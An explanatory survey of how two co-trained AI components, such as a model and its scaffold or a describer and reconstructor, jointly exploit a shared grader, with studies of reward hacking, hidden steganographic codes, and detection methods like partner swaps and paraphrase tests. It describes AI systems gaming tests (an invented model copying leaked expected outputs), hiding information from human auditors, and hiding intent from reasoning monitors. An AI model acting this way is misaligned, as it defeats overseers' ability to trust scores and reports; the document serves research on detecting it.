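# How two learning systems come to exploit the same grader together

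## What it means for two learners to exploit one grader

Developers of AI systems often improve two parts of a system using the same score. The parts may be a language model and its scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act as an agent by running commands, reading files and retrying after errors. Or one part may write answers while the other criticises them. Each part changes in response to both the score and the other part, which supplies much of its input during training. Usually the two come to work well together, as the developers hoped. Sometimes they instead come to exploit a mistake in the score in a way that neither could have managed alone.

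A *learner* is any component that changes in response to a score, such as a model's weights, a program, a prompt, a scoring guide or a population of candidate designs. A *grader* is whatever produces the score, such as a suite of software tests, a human rater or a second language model. The *proxy score* is the number the grader gives. It stands in for the *intended quality*, which is what the designers wanted to measure. Nobody observes intended quality directly, so researchers estimate it from evidence not used in training. Two learners *co-adapt* when each one's changes depend on the current state of the other. Co-adaptation isn't necessarily bad, since good teams also do it.

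### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, the model increasingly does whatever the grader rewards.

Graders make mistakes, and a learner under this kind of pressure tends to find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which autonomous cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars learn to block highway on-ramps. Vehicles on the ramps stand still, but traffic already on the highway moves freely, and the average goes up. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

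Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises $J$ under the proxy and lowers $J$ under the true reward. Their example is a house-cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. The proxy counts only the attic, so cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may choose among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and what matters in practice is whether a given training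 run finds the hack.

The general phenomenon has an older name, *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a regular pattern in data tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

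El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two degrees of collapse. Under the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, while under the strong form it does harm. They prove that which form holds depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount.

### The definition, with an invented example

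Now let there be two learners, in states $a$ and $b$. Write $R(a,b)$ for the proxy score of the pair and $U(a,b)$ for its intended quality. (The notation has a near relative in *WHALE* (2026), which writes $J(\theta,h)$ for the average verifier score of a model with weights $\theta$ inside a harness $h$, and improves the two in alternating phases.) Suppose training moves the pair from $(a_0,b_0)$ to $(a_1,b_1)$. *Mutual exploitation* has happened if three things hold:

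- The proxy score rose: $R(a_1,b_1) > R(a_0,b_0)$.
- Quality did not: $U(a_1,b_1) \le U(a_0,b_0)$.
- The gain depends on the pairing: $I = R(a_1,b_1) - R(a_1,b_0) - R(a_0,b_1) + R(a_0,b_0)$ is clearly above zero.

The *interaction* $I$ is what the two changes add when made together, minus the sum of what each adds alone.

In a hypothetical case, developers have improved both parts of a coding agent, its scaffold and its model, against the same automatic tests. The new scaffold happens to leave the tests' expected outputs in a temporary file, and the new model has learned to look for such a file and copy from it.

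| Scaffold | Model | Proxy score $R$ | Quality $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 50 | 50 |
| new | old | 48 | 48 |
| old | new | 49 | 49 |
| new | new | 80 | 45 |

The old model doesn't read the file, so the file only adds clutter. With the old scaffold, the new model wastes a step looking for a file that isn't there. The new scaffold and new model together score 80. The interaction is $80 - 48 - 49 + 50 = 33$, so the 30-point gain consists of $-2$ for the scaffold alone, $-1$ for the model alone and $+33$ for the combination. Meanwhile, quality fell from 50 to 45, which counts as a fall under Skalse and colleagues' definition. It also meets the test in *Correlated Proxies*, which counts reward hacking only when true reward drops below that of a baseline policy (here, the old pair). The definition of mutual exploitation is slightly looser than either, since it also covers cases where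 quality stays the same.

A second invented set of proxy scores is 50, 65, 65 and 80. The final score is the same as in the first set, and quality might fall just as far, but the interaction is zero. Each learner has found its own trick, so these are two ordinary cases of reward hacking, and developers can fix them one at a time.

They can't do that so easily with the first table. Restoring the old scaffold lowers the score from 80 to 49, and restoring the old model lowers it to 48. The new pair is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, at least among the options in the table, because no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes the end point of joint scaffold and weight training in these terms. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measures the distance from an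 equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching, alone, to its best reply, and that sum is zero for the new pair.

It is zero for the old pair as well. From 50, a new scaffold alone leads to 48 and a new model alone to 49, so the table holds two equilibria, and the worse one has the higher proxy score. An optimiser that swapped whole components one at a time and kept only improvements could not get from one to the other. Real learners move in smaller steps that the table leaves out. A scaffold might leave behind a fragment of useful output, a model might use it now and then, and a later scaffold might leave more. Each of those steps can raise the score by itself, even though swapping either whole component alone does not.

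### Dependence on a partner is not yet exploitation

An interaction of 33 is not, by itself, evidence that anything is wrong. The same proxy scores could arise if the new scaffold contained a good debugger and the developers had trained the new model to use it. In the new scaffold, the old model would ignore the debugger and score slightly lower because of the longer instructions. With the old scaffold, the new model would call a command that doesn't exist. The new model and new scaffold would still score 80 together, but in this case the quality would also be 80.

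Interactions this large occur between components that nobody trained together. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five off-the-shelf models in four configurable harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.14% in the harness OpenHands and 30.16% in the harness PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49.21% and 60.32%. The interaction is 38.09 points, more than in the invented case. Judging by the agents' logs, part of it may come from how time limits on commands are set, which doesn't require a flaw in the grader. PI's shell sets no time limit, so a command that hangs can block a run permanently, but GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most of its calls.

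Deliberate fitting has a similar effect. *MoHA* (2026) adapts harnesses for video-analysis agents to particular models and then swaps them. GPT-5.5 scored 77.3 with its own harness and 71.6 with the one made for Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen model scored 65.2 with its own harness and 50.4 with GPT-5.5's, which was below the 53.9 it scored with the harness both models started with. The interaction, which is the sum of the two losses from swapping, is 20.5 points. The ordinary reading is surely that each harness suits the model it was made for.

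In exchanges like these, called *partner swaps*, a tester replaces a learner's partner with an earlier or independent one, or removes it, and compares the scores. Lanctot and colleagues used an early version on agents that learned to play laser tag in a small grid world. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired player one from one run with player two from another. On the smallest map, the average reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 71.7% on the largest map, where the players see less of each other, and 0.3% in an apple-gathering game that needs no coordination. The laser-tag agents had grown used to one partner without fooling anyone.

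A swap can also show no interaction between the two learners. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between improving a harness and fine-tuning a model, and reports all four combinations for one round: 78 of 102 tasks solved with both old, 82 with either one new, and 86 with both new. The measured interaction is zero, but repeat runs differ by around two tasks, so a true interaction of a few tasks in either direction would also fit these numbers. The result also depends on which replacement is used, and the old harness in that comparison was closely related to the new one. On a different benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the same fine-tuned model solved 35.0% of problems in its own harness and 24.7% in a minimal third-party scaffold. The original model solved 34.7% in the third-party scaffold, so fine-tuning had lowered the score there by 10 percentage points.

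None of this measures $U$. To measure it, testers need an *outside evaluator*, a measure of quality that nobody used to train or select either learner. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single learner. The experimenters trained the learner on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which agreed with a panel of reference graders 76–82% of the time. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark independent of both, performance peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

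An outside evaluator can also catch joint failures that a partner swap would miss. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes failures that no participant triggers alone. In one of its models, each agent $i$ raises its own metric $x_i$. The common goal improves with the total until the total passes a threshold, and then the goal collapses. Fishing fleets in separate regions behave like this when each can see only its local stock. Since each metric depends only on one agent's own actions, the interaction in the proxy is zero. All the damage is in $U$, so a partner swap measured on the proxy would not detect it.

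### Four ways to couple two learners

Two learners can answer to one fixed grader. *JoMoHa* (2026) has this design: one language model, the Engineer, writes a harness, another, the Solver, attempts the task inside it, and both learn from the same outcome. $R$ is then a single function that stays put while $a$ and $b$ move, so a rise in $R$ means the same thing from start to finish. (The danger that JoMoHa tries to avert is a different one. A poor harness spoils the experience from which the Solver learns, the Solver gets weaker, and the two drag each other down. A pair that fails in that way at least has a falling score to show for it.)

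One learner can also grade the other, as when a critic scores a writer's drafts while developers retrain the critic on those same drafts. Each score then depends on the critic's current state as well as the draft. If the writer's scores rise from 50 to 80, the writer may have improved or the critic may have become more lenient, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

One learner can also choose the other's tasks. When a system writes practice problems for a solver, easier problems raise the solver's average score even if the solver hasn't changed.

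Finally, the rewards can oppose each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have no shared score to inflate.

Only the design with one fixed grader for both learners meets the strict definition, because the other three lack either a constant $R$ or a shared one. Those three are still relevant because in all four designs, part of each learner's score depends on its partner. A learner can therefore gain by making its partner's job or judgment easier, or by specialising in one partner's quirks, without getting better at anything else. Any change that stops a learner from gaining through an easier job or judgment for its partner is a form of *decoupling*. Partner swaps and outside evaluators also apply to all four designs, although the numbers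 are harder to interpret when the grader learns.

### Fixed graders and changing graders

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which the evaluator also changes in response. A fixed grader has a fixed set of errors, and training amounts to a search through them. In Wahi's example, a production system that revised its prompts automatically adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

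Searching over more candidates makes this worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses a learned verifier to pick the best of $N$ candidate programs. As $N$ grows, the verifier's score for its picks keeps rising, but their true reward peaks near $N = 512$ and then declines to 0.104. Picking by running the programs reached 0.831 at $N = 2048$, so good candidates were available.

The same pattern appears in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learns to give explanations that cite causes, while an exact verifier tracks the true score. One flawed verifier checks only whether the right causes appear and does not penalize wrong ones. After 150 steps of training against it, the proxy score was 0.974 and the true score was 0.692. The average number of citations had grown from 6.1 to 7.4 because the model was padding its explanations. The true score had started at about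 0.731 (± 0.020), so it fell only slightly. The missed improvement was larger, since training against the exact verifier brought the same model to an average true score of 0.871.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards (RLVR), describes the mechanism with two numbers: $p$, the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$, the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The reward depends only on $p$, so training can raise both $p$ and $q$ at once. The invented scaffold and model fit this description if their scores are percentages of tasks and the tests pass every correct answer. Acceptance rose from 50% to 80% while correct answers fell from 50% to 45%, so $q$ rose from zero to 35 in 80, or about 44%.

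When the grader changes, a score of 80 today can't be compared directly with a score of 50 last month. Testers can track the change with a *fixed probe*, a set of labelled examples chosen before training, on which they retest the grader as training proceeds. A changing grader can also improve. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* compared a frozen verifier with one that learned from its mistakes. In each of ten rounds, the verifier picked 32 programs from a pool of 512. In one arm, the system then ran those 32 and retrained the verifier on the results. True reward fell from 0.154 to 0.125 under the frozen verifier and roughly doubled, to 0.306, under the retrained one. Results from outside the loop that keep a changing grader accurate in this way are called an *anchor*. They had an advantage here because the bad programs that the verifier scored highest were among those the system ran next.

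Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Part of their hypothesis is that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilise the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them. Their clearest example supports only some of this. Baker and colleagues had found that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning could catch reward hacking in coding tasks, but that once the monitor's verdict was used in training, models could learn to keep hacking and hide their intent. This shows a learner adapting to a grader that people had altered, not two learners settling on a shared blind spot. The two accounts are also easier to reconcile than they look, because running a program gives a verdict that neither the program's author nor the verifier can influence.

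Correct labels may not prevent exploitation if the other learner decides which examples get them. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to score them, and rewards the scoring for agreement with ground truth. It warns that if the scorer is trained on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the writing side may collapse into empty or trivially wrong answers. These are very easy to judge, so the scorer earns a high reward by correctly marking them close to zero. Every label is correct, but the scorer no longer sees solutions that are hard to judge. Testing it on a fixed set of real attempts would reveal this gap, which doesn't show in its training reward.

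## Pairs of networks that pass hidden codes to satisfy a shared loss

Some pairs of networks score well by passing a message. The first network converts an input into an intermediate output, and the second reconstructs the input from it. Training reduces a *loss*, a score for which lower is better, that measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Designers usually want the intermediate output to be useful in its own right, as a map, a reason or an explanation, but the loss depends only on whether the second network can decode it. Because one fixed grader scores both networks, these pairs fall under the strict definition of mutual exploitation.

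### A map with a photograph inside it

CycleGAN is a method for translating one kind of image into another without matched examples to copy from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) One translator, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map $Fx$, and the other, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph $Gy$. Two more networks, which learn to spot generated images, push the outputs to look like real maps and real photographs. That alone would let $F$ draw a convincing map of the wrong place, so training also minimises the *cycle-consistency loss*:

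$$\|GFx - x\| + \|FGy - y\|$$

The first term is small when a photograph survives the trip to a map and back.

A map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof and the position of each tree, so a great many photographs share one map. From the visible map alone, $G$ could produce a plausible roof but not the right one. Yet its reconstructions of photographs that were not in the training data were nearly identical to the originals. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed solid grey there, but $G$ reproduced the dots perfectly. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

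The map did contain the missing detail. When Chu and colleagues boosted the local contrast, a faint, fine-grained texture appeared in areas that look blank, more than in a real map treated the same way. By a rough count, an image has room for this detail. A colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 brightness values. If each value carries one hidden bit by shifting a single level out of 256, the image can hold about 24 kilobytes of hidden data, the size of a small compressed photograph.

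To find out where the information sat, they added random noise $z$ to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(Fx+z) - GFx\|_1$$

$V$ was already near its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise of the same strength that varied slowly across the image, and so changed its low-frequency content, did little harm. $G$ therefore took most of the information it used from the faint texture, and little from the low-frequency content, which includes everything a person recognises as the map.

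The code also had some structure. Chu and colleagues made two separate edits to a photograph, each placing a tree at a different spot in a field, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ generated both trees with no unexpected artefacts. Adding one of the changes to the map of a different scene did not reliably produce a tree.

The results so far could have come from $F$ alone learning to find faint patterns to which $G$ happened to respond. Neural networks often respond strongly to tiny, carefully chosen changes in their input, and inputs altered this way are known as *adversarial examples*. To test whether $G$ was also contributing, Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph $x^*$ and an arbitrary map $y_0$, then adjusted the map in many small steps until they had a map $y^*$ for which $Gy^*$ looked like $x^*$. A faint change was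 enough for virtually any starting map. The necessary change, $y^* - y_0$, shrank as CycleGAN trained, which means $G$ was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns and so making $F$'s task easier.

This last piece of evidence is weaker than the rest because Chu and colleagues report the trend without figures and did not compare it with a $G$ trained only to produce realistic photographs. Such a $G$ might also become more sensitive as it learned fine detail. Cooperation is still the more likely explanation, because the cycle loss directly trains $G$ to respond to whatever $F$ puts in its maps.

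Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the maps got worse, though they conjectured that translators unable to hide information might learn more meaningful correspondences. They did show a different kind of harm, which is that anyone who can alter a map imperceptibly can make $G$ output a photograph of their choosing.

### Selecting words that give away the answer

In *cooperative rationalisation*, which Lei and colleagues published in 2016, the message is a choice of words. A generator selects a few words from a text, and a predictor guesses the text's label from those words alone. Both train on the predictor's loss. The designers hope that if the selected words are enough to predict the label, they are also the reason for it.

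Suppose the texts are film reviews and the labels are "positive" and "negative". The generator receives the whole review, so it can infer the label. It could then select a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The predictor only needs to learn which mark goes with which label to be right whenever the generator is. The loss is then very low, even though the punctuation mark selected as the "reason" for the label doesn't explain it. A length limit on the selection won't prevent this, because picking one word out of a hundred can convey up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits and a two-way label needs only one.

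*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) adds a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words the generator didn't select. The generator is trained to make the first predictor accurate and the complement predictor inaccurate. If it selects only a comma, "superb" and "moving" remain, and the complement predictor can easily predict the label from them, so the generator has to select those words as well. In one version, the generator first predicts the label, then selects words using both the text and that prediction. Without the complement predictor, this would make the comma trick even easier.

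The pair can also get stuck on a poor selection without passing a hidden code. Suppose that, early in training, the generator happens to favour the reviewer's sign-off, which lets a predictor guess the label correctly 80% of the time. The sentence containing the verdict would raise that to 95%. The made-up accuracies below show what happens when each network is paired with a partner used to a different sentence.

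| Generator selects | Predictor trained on sign-offs | Predictor trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| sign-off | 80 | 50 |
| verdict | 55 | 95 |

When the pair scores 80, the score drops to 55 if the generator switches to verdicts, because the predictor has hardly seen any. It drops to 50 if the predictor retrains on verdicts while the generator keeps sending sign-offs. Neither network can raise the score by changing alone. The worse equilibrium also has the lower score here, so neither network is exploiting the grader. But developers who see only the 80 can't tell that 95 was available.

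Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, addressed this with a second predictor that sees the whole text. The generator gives every word an attention weight, which sets both the word's probability of being selected and how strongly it counts for the new predictor. If the generator puts 90% of the weight on the sign-off and 10% on the verdict, the new predictor can still learn that the verdict is the better clue. Training then shifts weight toward the verdict, and the selection shifts with it. This lets the pair move away from a poor selection, but it doesn't by itself rule out the comma trick, since a generator can put its attention on a comma as easily as it can select one.

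### Describing a model's hidden state in English

In 2026 the same arrangement was used to inspect language models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token (a word or part of one). Slava Chalnev and a team at the AI company Anthropic independently devised a way to describe activations in English using a pair of language models. A describer $D$ reads an activation $h$ and writes a short text, and a reconstructor $B$ estimates $h$ from the text. Anthropic calls the pair a natural language autoencoder and uses it to audit its Claude models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train both models to reduce $\|h - B(D(h))\|^2$ in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for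 a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text became garbled as the reconstruction score rose, so the two models had found a private code, though one that was easy to spot. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start, in which they train both models on summaries written by Claude before the joint training. A penalty then keeps the describer near its starting point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty measures how far the describer's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start, so training has to balance reconstruction against keeping the initial writing style.

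A code could still hide in readable English, for instance in the order of the points or the choice of synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering finished descriptions and reconstructing from the altered text. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French caused only small drops in the score, and the drops did not grow during training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the score more, as did removing claims that contradicted each other. They attribute both results to lost information, which is surely right for the shortening. The effect of removing contradictions is harder to explain this way, because if contradictory claims help the reconstructor, it is getting something from them that a person who takes the text at face value would not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it likely that enough training would produce a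 hidden code, though they have not seen one in their warm-started runs.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that the reconstruction score could never reveal such a code. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent relabelling of texts, such as one that swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the describer writes and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The combined system is

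$$(B\sigma^{-1})(\sigma D) = BD,$$

so every activation comes back exactly as before, while a human reader now learns about the wrong animal.

Denamganaï tested whether trained pairs do anything like this, using two released pairs for the models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. When an outside model reworded the Qwen pair's descriptions, the reconstruction moved by a median of 0.021, where 1 is the distance to a reconstruction from an unrelated conversation's description. Denamganaï had predicted substantial damage. However, 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, and these can't be identified from their wording. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 0.152, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that the pair's conventions lie in word order. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English too, so this mainly shows that the measure can register damage.

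Denamganaï also ran a partner swap. The task was to pick out the true account of a conversation from rivals with one or two altered claims, by comparing each account with the describer's text inside a reconstructor. For Qwen, an outside reconstructor from the Gemma pair did as well as the describer's own partner (a difference of −0.3 percentage points, 95% interval −7.4 to 6.8). For Gemma, the describer's own partner did better by 12.2 points, but it did worse by 18 points when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. This reversal remains unexplained. The Gemma pair may therefore have a private convention, though there is no sign of one in the Qwen pair.

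The descriptions had a more ordinary fault, in that many of their details were wrong. Denamganaï had a language model do the same task from the descriptions alone. For Qwen, this closed 12% of the gap between the model's score with an unrelated description and a perfect score, and for Gemma it closed about 25%. A model reading the conversation itself closed more than 90%. The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but contained little reliable information about its content.

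Training can make this worse. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, trained a pair for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and used Claude to check the describer's claims against the original text. Between the warm start and the end of training, the fraction of variance explained rose from 0.61 to 0.70, while the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6%. This meets two of the three conditions for mutual exploitation, a rising proxy score and falling quality. The third, that the gain depends on the pairing, is doubtful. Zhang and Turner didn't swap partners, and Denamganaï, who did so with another pair for the same model, found no such dependence. The describer may instead have learned to write text that any reconstructor can use. The decline also doesn't occur in every pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly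 constant rate of false claims in the pairs they trained for Claude models.

Zhang and Turner then started a second pair on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. This pair scored 0.68, almost as high as the normal pair, though only 0.7% of its claims were true. One of their explanations is that the few true fragments account for most of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make things up, and a pair trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which discusses that word, scored 0.67. Their other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode, which would be a private code in fluent English. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

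In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several abilities over 500 training steps, averaging 12 runs. Every measure improved in the first 100 steps, including how well the descriptions revealed the period of a book excerpt or the method behind a mathematical answer. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising while those two measures declined. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation had replaced details useful to an auditor.

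### What perturbation can detect and prevent

Adding noise to a map and paraphrasing a description both test whether information disappears when the overt message stays the same. These tests require few resources and need neither labels nor a second partner, but they can miss a hidden code or suggest one that isn't there.

A large drop doesn't prove there is a code, because a network can be fragile to tiny changes that no partner made. The noise test and the dots on the roof together make the CycleGAN case convincing, because $G$ could not have placed the dots correctly without information from somewhere.

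A small drop in reconstruction accuracy after paraphrasing or translation doesn't prove that there is no code. Suppose a describer writes "dog" for every cat. A paraphrase turns "dog" into "hound" and a French translation turns it into "chien", but a reconstructor that handles synonyms well will still recover the cat. These tests catch codes that depend on the form of the message, such as word choice, but miss codes that depend on its meaning. To find those, an outside reader has to take the words literally and check whether the description is accurate.

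Developers can also perturb the channel during training, so that the learners never benefit from a fragile code. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists blurring, compression and added noise as established ways to stop CycleGAN from hiding information. Noise still leaves some capacity, though. By Shannon's formula, a channel carries at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + S/N)$ bits per value, where $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A hidden signal with a third of the noise's amplitude has $S/N = 1/9$ and can carry about 0.076 bits per value. In the 256-pixel image, that is nearly 2 kilobytes, down from 24. To use this capacity, the pair would have to learn to spread its code over many pixels, which is harder than what Chu and colleagues observed but not impossible.

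The main drawback is that the perturbed pair may no longer be able to satisfy the loss. A photograph has no place names on it, so a system that translates a map into a photograph and back can restore the names only by hiding them in the photograph. Wu and colleagues therefore added a legitimate route for this information, similar to the extra image channel that Chu and colleagues had proposed. A small network marks the features of the map that have no counterpart in photographs and passes them directly to the second translator, while noise added to the generated photograph disrupts any hidden copy. This also removes a reason for the system to invent such features when it translates a photograph into a map.

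On French aerial images, where the training maps had place names and the test maps did not, 66.1% of the pixels in StegoGAN's maps were within a tight tolerance of the real ones, against 15.1% for CycleGAN. On scans of healthy brains, the rate of pixels showing invented tumours fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the noise. StegoGAN only matched CycleGAN when both sets of training images contained the same kinds of object, which is some evidence against the conjecture that translators would find more meaningful correspondences if they couldn't hide anything.

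The legitimate route also needs a limit, so StegoGAN penalises the system for each feature it sends that way. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, the share of accurate pixels on a set of Google maps fell from 41.7% to 26.7%. They explain that the system could then send everything by that route, so the second translator did not learn to read the photograph.

Perturbation helps less with descriptions in English, because a paraphrase of a false claim is still false. Bazzani and Mossing instead anchored the descriptions to the source text. A language model checked the descriptions against the text, and the describer received extra reward for true claims and lost some for false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which are hard to mark as false. Applying it for only the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate.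 The only clear drawback was that the describer became worse at detecting concepts that the experimenters had inserted into the activations.

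## A model and its scaffold optimised against the same verifier

In the pairs described so far, both learners are neural networks, and training makes small adjustments to the weights of each. In an agent, training adjusts the model's weights, but the scaffold is ordinary code that a person or another language model has to rewrite. SIA, a system that the company Hexo Labs described in May 2026, improves both the model and the scaffold against one *verifier*, an automatic grader that checks the agent's work. Hebbar and colleagues, who built SIA, argue that improving both against the same verifier is open to a new form of Goodhart's law.

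### How SIA works

SIA starts from a task description and a verifier. A meta-agent, which is a call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a first scaffold for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The scaffold contains a system prompt and code that carries out tool calls and extracts the final answer. The agent attempts the task, and the system logs every prompt, response, tool result and answer. A Feedback-Agent, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reads the log, the scaffold's code and the scores, and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold while the weights stay fixed or start a round of reinforcement learning while the scaffold stays fixed. If it chooses training, it also picks the learning algorithm.

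The design allows these actions in any order, but on all three tasks that Hebbar and colleagues report, the Feedback-Agent edited the scaffold first and trained the weights only once scaffold edits had stopped helping. They give scores for the initial agent, the best scaffold with the original weights, and the best result after training.

| Task | Score (higher is better) | Initial | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights |
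|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | share of charges correct | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul kernel | 1,500 / runtime in microseconds | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| RNA denoising | normalised accuracy, 1 is perfect | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

In LawBench, the agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and must name the charge from 191 possibilities. The scaffold edits built a conventional text classifier based on short sequences of characters, then tuned its settings. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write better classification scripts.

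TriMul is an operation inside AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes. The agent writes a kernel, a small program that runs the operation on a graphics chip, and a faster kernel earns a higher score. Scaffold edits brought the runtime down to 12,483 microseconds, and weight training brought it down to 1,017.

The denoising task is to restore gene activity that a sequencing machine missed. During the scaffold phase, the agent tuned the settings of a standard method, MAGIC. The first checkpoint after weight training added two lines of code that round every estimate to a whole number no lower than zero. This step raised the score from 0.241 to 0.289, and scaffold search had never produced it.

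An abstract for what appears to be the same system, *SIA-W*, reports a far smaller benefit from training on the kernel task, where runtime fell by 19% relative to the scaffold-only version, compared with 91.9% in the longer paper. The gains on the other two tasks are closer to the paper's, at 16 percentage points instead of 20.1 on LawBench and 19% instead of 20% on denoising. One possible reason for the smaller kernel gain is that the scaffold search behind the abstract had already found a much faster kernel before training began. The size of the kernel result seems to depend heavily on the run.

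### What the scores can show

The results do show that weight training helped after scaffold edits had stalled. They can't show whether the gain depended on the pairing, because that calculation needs a fourth score, for the trained model in the initial scaffold. If $x$ is that missing score on LawBench, the interaction is

$$I = 70.1 - 50.0 - x + 13.5 = 33.6 - x.$$

If the trained model did no better than the original in the initial scaffold, $x$ would be 13.5, and the whole 20.1-point gain from training would depend on the new scaffold. If the trained model could write its good script in either scaffold, $x$ would be close to 70 and the interaction would be strongly negative. A single partner swap would distinguish these cases, but Hebbar and colleagues don't report one.

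The verifier used to optimise the model and its scaffold also produces the reported scores. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, says developers must measure gains on a verifier that nobody has optimised against, because otherwise the reported gain is an overestimate.

On LawBench, the problem may extend to the test cases. The benchmark has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases. Hebbar and colleagues describe the test cases as held out, but also describe each training attempt as a script "executed against the test split". If that wording is accurate, the reward was calculated on the same 913 cases as the final score of 70.1%. The scaffold phase has a similar weakness, since the Feedback-Agent reads full logs of the agent's attempts on the evaluation data.

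Selecting scripts that scored well by luck explains little of the climb to 70.1%. With 913 cases, the standard error for a script with a true accuracy of 50% is about 1.7 percentage points, and the luckiest of 1,000 such scripts would score about 55%. Repeated rewards could also have fitted the scripts to these particular cases, but measuring that effect would require new cases. Hexo Labs' code repository, hexo-ai's *SIA (Self-Improving AI)*, keeps evaluation data in a private folder that the agent never sees. If the reported runs used that layout, the agent couldn't have copied the answers, but training would still have favoured whatever scored well on those cases.

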